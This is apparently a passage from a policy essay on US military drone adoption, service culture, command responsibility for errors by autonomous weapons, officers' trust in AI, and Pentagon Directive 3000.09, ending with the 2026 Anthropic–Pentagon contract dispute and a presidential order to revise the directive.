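The Air Force adopted an uncrewed aircraft much earlier. The Predator, a slow, propeller-driven surveillance aircraft that a crew operates remotely, first flew in 1994 and was flying over Bosnia a year later. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff and a former fighter pilot, wanted his service to run it, and in 1996 the Pentagon gave it to the Air Force rather than the Army. In 2001 the Air Force armed it with Hellfire missiles. The Predator was useful against enemies who could not shoot back, but it could not survive modern air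 defences, so it could not compete with fighters in a major war.

The Predator competed with fighters for money and people. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan created far more demand for Predators than the Air Force could meet. In a speech in April 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained that getting more surveillance aircraft to the troops had been "like pulling teeth". He blamed people who were stuck in old ways, although he acknowledged that the supply had doubled in recent months.

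That June, Gates dismissed the Air Force's civilian secretary, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley. He cited the mishandling of nuclear weapons and parts, though he had also clashed with them over how many F-22 fighters to buy. Grant nevertheless counts the dismissals as a turning point for uncrewed aircraft. Gates replaced Moseley with General Norton Schwartz, a transport pilot rather than a fighter pilot. The Air Force was soon training more drone pilots each year than fighter and bomber pilots combined, and it created a separate career for them.

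The status of drone crews rose more slowly than their numbers. Air Force Colonel Bradley Hoagland, writing for the Brookings Institution in 2013, found that over five years drone pilots had been promoted to major at a rate 13 percent lower than other officers. In February 2013 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta created a medal that drone operators could receive and ranked it above the Bronze Star, which the services award for heroism or merit in a combat zone. Veterans' groups protested, and Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, cancelled the medal within about two months.

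Under Rosen's theory, low promotion rates should have kept the new specialty from becoming established. The Air Force still flew Predators in large numbers, under continued pressure from Gates and the wars. Promotion rates also improved, and in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that drone pilots had been promoted at about the same rates as other Air Force pilots since 2013.

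### Drones that fly beside fighters

The Air Force's newest uncrewed aircraft will do work much closer to a fighter's. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jets that will fly beside crewed fighters, carry weapons and sensors, and take instructions from one of the fighters' pilots. In June 2026 the Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics the first production contracts, and six other companies will compete to write the software that flies the aircraft (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). By the end of July the first Ohio-built aircraft had left Anduril's production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its model (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*).

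The Air Force's first plan for the fleet shows how closely it ties these aircraft to crewed ones. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then the service's civilian secretary, used a planning figure of 1,000 drones, based on two for each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35s. On that reasoning, a smaller crewed fleet would need fewer drones, whereas a service that saw drones as replacements would buy more of them as it bought fewer fighters.

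One practical reason to keep a pilot nearby is that an enemy can jam the long-distance links that a Predator depends on, while a short link between two aircraft is harder to break. Spataro and colleagues are not convinced, and cite studies in which groups of autonomous drones remained effective after losing up to 90 percent of their communications, and did worse when people intervened directly. They add that if a supervisor does need to be close, an existing aircraft such as the E-2 radar plane could carry one, without a new fighter designed for the purpose. Neither side has experience of a war between well-equipped air forces to draw on, so the Air Force's choice is defensible, but it is also the one pilots would be expected to prefer.

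### The Army kept the wrong drone

Army aviation shows that culture can also keep a poor machine in service. The Army began attaching Shadow drones to its Apache helicopter units in 2014 to fill the gap left by the scout helicopters it was retiring. It picked the Shadow because it already owned the aircraft and because an Apache pilot could take control of one from the cockpit.

Steckler, who served in one of the units, says the pairing failed because the Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. The drone's controls also added to the work of an already busy Apache crew. Infantry brigades had valued the Shadow as a simple surveillance aircraft, but a former operator recalls that aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

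The Army still kept the Shadow until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It rewarded officers for persevering with the pairing of Shadows and Apaches, and gave those lower down few ways to report that it was not working. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that the Shadow programme would end, it was still publishing papers that praised the drone's work with Apaches.

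Army aviators did not keep the drone out. They fitted it into an organisation built around the helicopter, where it performed so badly that they would have lost little by excluding it. That failure is weak evidence about what a better drone could do in a larger role.

The Marine Corps may offer better evidence of pilots blocking drones. According to a dissertation by Lieutenant Colonel Scott Cuomo, which *Winged Luddites* summarises, senior Marine aviators spent years protecting their plan for new crewed aircraft while the infantry asked for an armed drone to watch over them. The Air Force had flown the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, in combat since 2007, so the technology worked, but the Marines did not buy their own Reapers until about 2021. But Air Force drones could meet part of the need in the meantime, and the Marines had a much smaller budget than the Air Force.

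### Culture against cost and usefulness

Grant, who put usefulness and steady money ahead of culture, sorted his ten programmes by how capable each aircraft was meant to be.

| Aircraft | Service | Capability | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkStar | Air Force | High | Stealthy reconnaissance | The Pentagon cancelled it |
| X-45 | Air Force | High | Strikes on air defences | The Air Force left the programme in 2006 |
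| X-47 | Navy | High | Carrier demonstrator | Flights ended in 2015 |
| UCLASS | Navy | High | Carrier surveillance and strike | The Pentagon replaced it with a tanker |
| Global Hawk | Air Force | Medium | High-altitude surveillance | Entered service |
| Reaper | Air Force | Medium | Surveillance and strike | Entered service |
| Fire Scout | Navy | Medium | Surveillance from ships | Entered service |
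| Triton | Navy | Medium | Ocean surveillance | Entered service |
| Predator | Air Force | Low | Surveillance, later strike | Entered service |
| Pioneer | Navy | Low | Spotting for ships' guns | Entered service |

None of the four most capable aircraft entered service, while the other six did. Both explanations fit this pattern. The four were technically the most ambitious, as Grant's account would predict. Three of them were also steps towards aircraft that would do the work of a fighter or bomber in defended airspace, as the cultural account would predict.

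Neither DarkStar nor Global Hawk threatened fighter pilots, and usefulness clearly mattered in both cases. DarkStar flew badly and failed, while Global Hawk worked well enough to enter service despite its high cost. But these cases are limited evidence, because none of the ten aircraft in the study both took over a fighter's main work and clearly met the tests of cost and performance. The study therefore cannot show how pilots would have treated one that did.

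Spataro and colleagues try to show the influence of culture more directly. In one carrier air wing, nearly 52 percent of the leaders had graduated from the Navy's elite weapons or test-pilot schools, compared with about 20 percent of all naval aviators. Spataro and colleagues argue that these officers choose and train successors who think as they do. That may well be true, but a navy would promote its best flyers whatever they thought of drones, and the figures do not measure their views. Aviators made up 26 percent of the Navy's admirals in 2015, according to the essay, which is far from a majority. Two of the essay's three authors fly in Super Hornets themselves, so naval aviators evidently do not all agree about drones.

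In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), the political scientists Schneider and Macdonald give beliefs a larger role than Grant does. They argue that threats, budgets and technology left the United States free to choose among several different uncrewed forces. In their account, each service's view of its own identity shaped the choice, as did ideas about technology and casualties that influential advocates promoted.

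On this account, beliefs can speed automation up as well as slow it down. In 2000, for example, Congress set a goal that one-third of the aircraft for striking deep inside enemy territory should be uncrewed by 2010. Senator John Warner, who promoted the goal, thought the public would no longer accept heavy casualties. The services fell far short of the goal. Enthusiasm in Congress helped start programmes such as the X-45, but it could not make the services want the aircraft enough to finish the programmes.

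Troops who call in air strikes also distrust uncrewed aircraft, even though they have no flying careers to protect. In an earlier survey, the same two scholars found that these troops preferred crewed aircraft when friendly forces were under fire.

### Blocked or steered?

On balance, American pilots have steered uncrewed aircraft into supporting roles more than they have kept them out. Predators did surveillance and strikes where crewed fighters faced little opposition. Shadows scouted for helicopters, the MQ-25 will refuel fighters, and the Air Force's new uncrewed jets will follow a pilot's instructions. UCLASS is the most likely case of pilots helping to stop a more independent combat aircraft, but its cost and unproven technology might have stopped it anyway.

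A supporting role need not be permanent. Admiral John Richardson, who headed the Navy in 2016, defended the tanker as a way to give an uncrewed aircraft a real job on carriers, so that the Navy could learn to use it. Naval aircraft began by spotting for battleships' guns and later replaced battleships as the main weapon. But that change took two decades and a war, and the Navy has just committed itself to another generation of crewed fighters.

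Giving drones supporting roles may even increase how much machines decide. A Predator crew flew one aircraft by remote control and chose when to fire. In 2016 Rear Admiral Michael Manazir, then the Navy's director of air warfare, imagined one F-35 pilot leading three drones spread across a front of 100 miles. No pilot can fly a fighter and steer three other aircraft by hand, so software has to do most of the flying and make some of the tactical decisions. Pilots have protected their place in the cockpit by insisting on drones as wingmen, but they have also given the services a reason to delegate more to machines than the Predator required.

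## Does fear of blame make officers resist delegating to machines?

When a drone's software attacks the wrong target, investigators will start with the officer who sent the drone. An officer who expects this has a personal reason not to delegate targeting decisions, even if the software is more accurate. The strength of that reason depends on what courts and superiors punish in practice.

### What commanders answer for

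A commander who orders a war crime is directly guilty of it. Command responsibility is a separate kind of guilt, for crimes that a commander did not order but failed to prevent or punish. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the laws of war, and the ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* gives the reasoning. Armed forces act under a command, so the law can restrain troops effectively only if it also reaches their superiors. A prosecutor has to prove three things beyond the crime itself:

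- **Effective control:** the superior had real power over the people who committed the crime.
- **Knowledge:** the superior knew about the crime or had reason to know.
- **Failure to act:** the superior did not take the available steps to prevent or punish it.

The two main treaties differ on what superiors must have known to be liable for their troops' breaches. Additional Protocol I, which extended the Geneva Conventions in 1977, holds them liable if they knew of a breach or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, according to the ICRC's text of *Article 86* (1977). Article 87 adds duties to teach troops the law, prevent breaches and punish them where necessary, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), is stricter because its Article 28 also covers a commander who "should have known",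 as reproduced in Public.Law's *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors*. The negotiators of Protocol I had deliberately dropped that phrase, according to an opinion published by the ICC.

Article 28 gives civilian superiors more protection than military commanders. The part that covers civilians, quoted in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, makes them liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A colonel may therefore have more reason to fear blame for a machine's mistake than the minister who bought it.

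The United States and Israel, whose forces supply most of the evidence below, are not parties to either treaty. Their officers answer to national military law, and are much more likely to be reprimanded or lose a command than to go to prison.

### An autonomous weapon hits a bus

Suppose a colonel lets a lieutenant launch an autonomous weapon that searches a valley for missile launchers. The weapon mistakes a bus for a launcher and kills 12 civilians.

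Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, which the lieutenant can commit but a weapon cannot. If the lieutenant launched the weapon in good faith, he or she probably made a mistake rather than committed a war crime. In that case the colonel is not guilty under this doctrine either, although the army could still discipline both for carelessness.

Now suppose the lieutenant keeps sending the weapon over the same road, indifferent to what it hits, and the colonel hears about it and does nothing. The lieutenant may now be guilty of indiscriminate attacks. All three elements are present because the colonel commands the lieutenant, knows the danger, and could have withdrawn the weapon or moved the search area away from the road.

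The hardest case is one in which a test report shows that the weapon confuses buses with launchers. If the colonel had the report, Protocol I may be enough to establish knowledge. A prosecutor would probably need the Rome Statute's "should have known" standard if the colonel never asked for test results. Protocol I, the weaker rule, therefore gives a cynical officer a reason not to ask for them.

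Even the stricter rule has produced few convictions. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander, for crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to how hard it is to control troops in another country. A commander whose weapon is out of contact could offer a similar defence.

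### The responsibility gap

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful death caused by a truly autonomous weapon. In his view, the programmers could not predict what the weapon would do, and may have warned the buyer of that. The commander did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it is meaningless. Because Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each wrongful death, he concluded that using such weapons is unethical. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, raise a similar worry about AI agents that set their own goals, because many interacting parts can behave in ways that nobody programmed.

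One reply is that commanders accept the risk when they launch a weapon. An artillery officer does not choose where a stray shell lands, yet is responsible for firing near a village. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it unfair to hold the commander responsible once the weapon really makes its own choices. But existing weapons search for a type of target, in an area and for a period that people have set, so the artillery comparison fits them fairly well.

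A second possibility is to hold developers liable. A firm that hid a known fault could be sued or prosecuted, though governments often shield their weapons suppliers. A third is to hold the state liable. Protocol I already makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in "War Torts" (2016) that states pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even when nobody intended it.

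All three replies may be philosophically sound, but they give officers different incentives. Holding commanders responsible gives them a reason to hesitate before delegating. If the treasury pays instead, victims may be better off, but officers have less to lose by delegating.

### Two opposite predictions

Fear of blame can make an officer either resist or favor delegating to a machine. Suppose an officer picks the wrong target in 4 of every 100 strikes and a machine does so in 2. If each of the officer's own errors brings 1 unit of blame, deciding in person brings the officer 4 units per 100 strikes.

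Suppose an officer makes 4 mistakes in every 100 decisions, a machine makes 2, and each of the officer's own mistakes brings one unit of blame. If superiors are three times as harsh on an officer who trusted a machine that failed, delegating brings 2 × 3 = 6 units of blame, compared with 4 for keeping the decision. The officer therefore keeps it, although the machine would make half as many mistakes. If the officer can instead pass on three-quarters of the blame for the machine's mistakes, delegating brings only 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 units. That officer would receive less blame by delegating even to a machine that erred 15 times in 100.

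Fear of blame could make officers less willing to delegate to machines, because military custom treats a commander as answerable for everything a unit does. It could also make them more willing, because people tend to blame the machine when a human and a machine fail together, according to research cited in Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026).

An officer may also be able to pass the blame down to a subordinate. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, though in this case the human operator takes the damage, which protects the technology and its makers. Senior officers, who have more say in whether to automate, could therefore feel safe doing so, while the sergeant at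 the screen has good reason to object.

### Who has taken the blame so far

Four well-documented accidents show how investigators and prosecutors have treated the people involved. The last is civilian, but it is the clearest example of a moral crumple zone.

| Accident | What the machine did | What people did | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Tracked an Iranian airliner correctly | The crew took it for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 | The Navy punished nobody |
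| Patriot battery, Iraq war, 2003 | Classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile | The crew fired, killing two airmen | No court martial is on public record |
| Kunduz hospital, Afghanistan, 2015 | Pointed a gunship first at an empty field, later at the correct building | The crew relied on a verbal description and attacked a hospital, killing 42 | The military disciplined 16 people but charged none |
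| Uber test car, Arizona, 2018 | Failed to recognise a pedestrian in time | The safety driver was not watching the road | The driver got three years' probation, and prosecutors did not charge Uber |

No military court convicted anyone in the three military cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that the *Vincennes* crew rejected correct information from their Aegis combat system. Yet the captain later received a medal for his time in command. The United States, rather than any officer, paid the victims' families $61.8 million in 1996.

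The soldiers who followed their machine in 2003 fared better than the airmen who disregarded theirs at Kunduz, which suggests that following the machine is safer for the operator. But the *Vincennes* crew also disregarded theirs and went unpunished. The Kunduz airmen may have fared worse because they hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, which caused an international outcry.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign when more people share a decision. Askonas and Howard wrote in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (2018) that they knew of only one case in 16 years in which an American drone had hit American troops. At least four groups had helped to approve that strike, which killed two servicemen in Afghanistan in 2011. Investigators criticised the communication between the groups but found nobody negligent.

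The Patriot accidents still led to a brake on automation, and this did not require the Army to punish anyone. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving Patriot crews more control over a system that had been largely automatic.

### Ground controllers and drones

Surveys can show whether officers are reluctant at all. The best-known one on drones, reported in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider 2018), ran from 2014 to early 2015 and covered about 450 American troops who direct air strikes from the ground or help to do so. Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it.

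In scenarios that were dangerous for both aircrew and ground troops, 63 percent of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft, and almost 90 percent did when the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high. They wanted pilots who shared some of the danger, a preference that has more to do with survival than blame. The armed drones of the time were remotely operated, so the survey is also weak evidence of attitudes to machine judgement.

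The survey is more useful as a test of whether stated preferences predict behaviour. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, a 2018 critique by Anderson, Blair and colleagues, compared the answers with combat records. Over 70 percent of Reaper strikes in the battle for Sirte in Libya were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly forces to put them at serious risk. In Manbij in Syria, Predators and Reapers made about 40 percent of the coalition's air strikes. Several of the critics flew these drones, and controllers under fire may have taken whatever aircraft was overhead. The battles also came after the survey, so opinions may have changed. Even so, troops' stated reluctance to have drones near them was a poor guide to what troops would request a few years later.

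Askonas and Howard attribute the distrust to unfamiliarity, but the survey only weakly supports this. On average, respondents had worked with uncrewed aircraft in 20 percent of their missions. Those with more experience liked the aircraft only slightly more than the others did, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Officers and AI

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, asked more directly about machine decisions. In October 2023 he surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system used in a major war and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the system's purpose, accuracy, autonomy and the loss of life involved, so he could estimate each feature's effect separately.

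On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person. Average trust was only 0.47 for systems that killed the most civilians. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. Trust did not depend on whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology, which weakens the competition argument, at least as an explanation of what officers trust.

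Some of the officers' comments concerned blame. One wanted accuracy above 95 percent from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". Lushenko also found more trust among officers who thought Congress should approve military AI, and suggests that such approval may shield commanders when things go wrong. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the result was only marginally significant and he measured officers' existing views on congressional approval rather than varying them.

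The sample was also small and unrepresentative, as Lushenko says in an article for the Modern War Institute. When he repeated the survey with nearly 500 officer cadets, they trusted AI more than their seniors did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems that helped the mission. Reluctance may therefore fade as the cadets replace today's commanders, unless experience makes them more cautious.

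Two newer studies measured decisions instead of opinions. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

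In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed the AI in switching to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. AI and human advisers influenced cadets almost equally, but cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing.

The study attributes the difference between the groups to military education, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, little better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores.

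Both groups seemingly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it appears to include people who were already right and kept their answer. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

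For the largest study, the Israeli *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from the AI than when it came from human officers. The difference was greatest when many civilians were likely to die. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026) reports that the difference disappeared when participants saw more detailed information behind the recommendation. Shereshevsky found no sign that people deferred to the machine, though he warns against relying on a single study.

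Of these results, this one fits the first prediction best, because participants were most wary of the machine in the strikes most likely to lead to an investigation. But they may just have cared more about getting those strikes right. Similarly, the extra detail may have helped them judge the target, or it may have given them something to show an investigator later. Either way, showing more detail on the screen removed their reluctance, so a military that wanted faster approvals could probably get them by redesigning the software.

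### Would officers behave this way in combat?

None of these experiments varied what would happen to participants after a mistake, so they show that many officers are wary of machines but not that fear of blame is the reason. An officer may also want to keep the decision because he believes people judge better. Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, authorised fire at the wrong location after his snipers, his machine-gun team and radio intercepts all seemed to confirm an enemy there. Two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos recalls telling his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He now thinks AI might have caught the mistake, but for reasons of judgement he wants it only to advise soldiers in close combat, never to decide for them.

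Participants in a study also know that researchers are watching and that nobody will die. They have time to think, and no superior is demanding more targets. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve weapons they do not trust. Orders, shortages or an enemy attack could make them do so.

According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, only a commander in the Israeli military can make the final decision to use force, and accountability is one of the practical reasons for involving a human. But this rule does not determine how carefully the commander checks before deciding. Operators in Gaza reportedly approved some of an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds, according to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* quoted by a reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

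Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty approvals were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much certainty senior commanders had chosen to require. If so, the officers using it had less to fear. An officer who follows an approved procedure can cite it after a mistake, but has to justify the delay if he departs from it. Fear of blame slows automation most where officers decide case by case whether to trust a machine. When standing orders from their superiors tell them to rely on it, the same fear gives them a reason to comply.

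## Does the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons hold anything back?

Directive 3000.09 is the main standing order on autonomous weapons for American officers. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, reissued it in January 2023. It binds the whole Pentagon, but it is not a law, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

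The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who selects the target of each attack, though many people believe it does one or the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy prohibits neither developing nor using such weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports".

### What the directive requires

The central standard in the Department of Defense's current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that people who command or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The text does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper called it a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains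 that human judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. On this reading, a captain who sends a missile to search a stretch of sea for enemy warships may have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody sees the target before the missile hits it.

Under the Pentagon's rule, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets by itself, and time its own shot, as long as an operator selects what it attacks. The operator may select a "specific target group" rather than a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but all tanks of a particular model do not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify, in which a brigade sends drones after a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier,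 and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one.

The directive requires both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or seek the operator's input. Operators must be able to understand its controls and switch functions off, and testers must recheck the safety features after any change to the system. These demands are serious, but the directive requires developers only to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" rather than eliminate them, and it leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

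Some autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which top officials must approve the weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They examine the design, the test plans, the risk to bystanders and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research official's place, and the three examine test results, training and a completed legal review.

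Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment and an operator can intervene;
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, under the same two conditions;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

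The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed systems. The deputy defense secretary can also waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the ordinary testing duties and the legal review still apply.

### Two imagined weapons

Suppose the Navy wants a gun that shoots down missiles and drones attacking a destroyer. The crew may have only seconds to react, so the gun picks its own targets while a sailor watches and can stop it. The Pentagon defines this as an autonomous weapon but exempts it from senior review because it defends a crewed ship against sudden attack and fires only at machines. The Navy still has to test it, obtain a legal review and record why the exemption applies. The exemption would no longer cover the gun if the Navy later set it to fire at people near the ship.

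Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches a 20-kilometre square for an hour and attacks any missile launcher of a certain type. An operator chooses the square but never sees the target. The drone needs senior review because it attacks rather than defends, and because it counts as autonomous, since a type of launcher is not a specific target group. Before building the drone, the Army must persuade the three officials that it will stay inside its square, stop when the hour is up and take account of the risk to lorries that look like launchers. Once the drone is built, the Army must return with test results. If the officials approve, the Army can use the drone in war to kill without anyone confirming its targets. Adding lorries to its list of targets would probably require a new review.

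The Army could avoid all this by having the drone send back a picture and wait for an operator to select the target. The drone would then be semi-autonomous and exempt, as long as it had no mode intended for choosing targets alone. The aircraft and most of its software could be identical. Anduril's Altius drones seem to work roughly this way. According to Just Security, they could plausibly carry out a whole attack alone, but the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision. The directive may be one reason for that, although caution about immature technology would lead to the same design.

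### What has it stopped?

There is no public list of the weapons that officials have reviewed, approved or refused. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. One of the few useful statements comes from Frank Kendall, who as the Pentagon's acquisition chief until January 2017 was one of the officials who had to approve such weapons. He told Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, that nothing even close to an autonomous lethal weapon had come before him (*Army of None*, 2018). If Kendall's account is complete, senior officials refused no weapons in the directive's first four years because nobody asked them for approval.

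Congress may know more about later years. Since 2023 it has passed laws that require the defense secretary to report any change to the directive within 30 days, to report annually until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to disclose waivers. But these reports go to congressional committees and don't have to be public.

As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not denied having one. It would be a mistake to credit the directive for this, because no public evidence shows that reviewers have rejected a weapon that was affordable, effective and needed. Such a rejection could have been kept secret, but so could a series of approvals.

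Observers disagreed about the directive from the beginning. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, stressed how hard it would be to get approval for them and described the 2012 version as in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal ones. The physicist Mark Gubrud, who published an article called "US Killer Robot Policy: Full Speed Ahead" in 2013, stressed that the Pentagon had written down a way to get that approval.

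The argument that the directive discouraged development rests mostly on incentives. A programme manager who expects to need approval from three busy officials, twice, has good reason to choose a semi-autonomous design. Some developers may also have believed the stories about a ban. The opposing argument is that developers dislike uncertainty, and with a published procedure they know what they must prove to get a weapon accepted. The exemptions for defensive and semi-autonomous weapons also let them automate a great deal without senior review.

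The directive makes it harder to develop weapons that choose their own targets in an attack, but barely restricts weapons that do everything except choose. It has therefore probably held back the first kind and shifted work to the second. How much work shifted also depends on how strictly the Pentagon applies the definitions. In 2014 it classed a new anti-ship missile, the LRASM, as semi-autonomous, although critics argued that the missile chose its own target once it was out of contact.

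The directive also covers only weapon systems. Software that recommends targets to a human staff, as Maven does, is not a weapon, so it appears to need no senior review, even though it may influence far more strikes than any autonomous drone. During the war with Iran in 2026, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) quotes Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, who blamed out-of-date information in Maven and the officials who had failed to correct it. Even a strict rule about who selects the target would not have prevented that mistake, since a person could have approved the strike using the same bad data.

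### Anthropic's contract

Early in 2026, the AI company Anthropic set a stricter limit on autonomous weapons than the directive does. The military was already using Anthropic's model Claude, under a contract that barred its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to permit any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

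Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, but argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. On surveillance, he argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected to letting a private company decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

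On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary could sabotage, and it restricts military contractors' use of the company's products. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. The military could not immediately stop using Anthropic's model, Claude, and used it on the first day of the war with Iran, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer.

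Each side had a reasonable worry. Elected governments normally decide how to use force, and a commander cannot rely on a supplier who may object in the middle of a war. But a company that knows its product is unreliable for some purpose has good reason not to sell it for that use. The directive would not have settled the dispute, because it allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review.

A supplier's refusal is a weak brake if a competitor will sell instead. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation. The terms it published rule out using its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, which would make it hard to build them into a weapon. But the first limit depends heavily on what Pentagon policy requires, and Directive 3000.09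 requires human judgement, which can be much less than control.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, and required a review every year after that. Trump relied largely on the competition argument, saying that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals were fielding autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

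The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but these provisions would make it much harder for a supplier to restrain military automation.

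The part of the memorandum on Directive 3000.09 does not tell Hegseth to abolish senior review or the standard of human judgement. The title of the privacy group EPIC's response, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), goes further than that part of the text. The memorandum calls for "rigorous" testing and keeps commanders accountable. Critics had reason to expect a looser directive, since the memorandum also tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but the outcome depends on which barriers Hegseth considers unnecessary.

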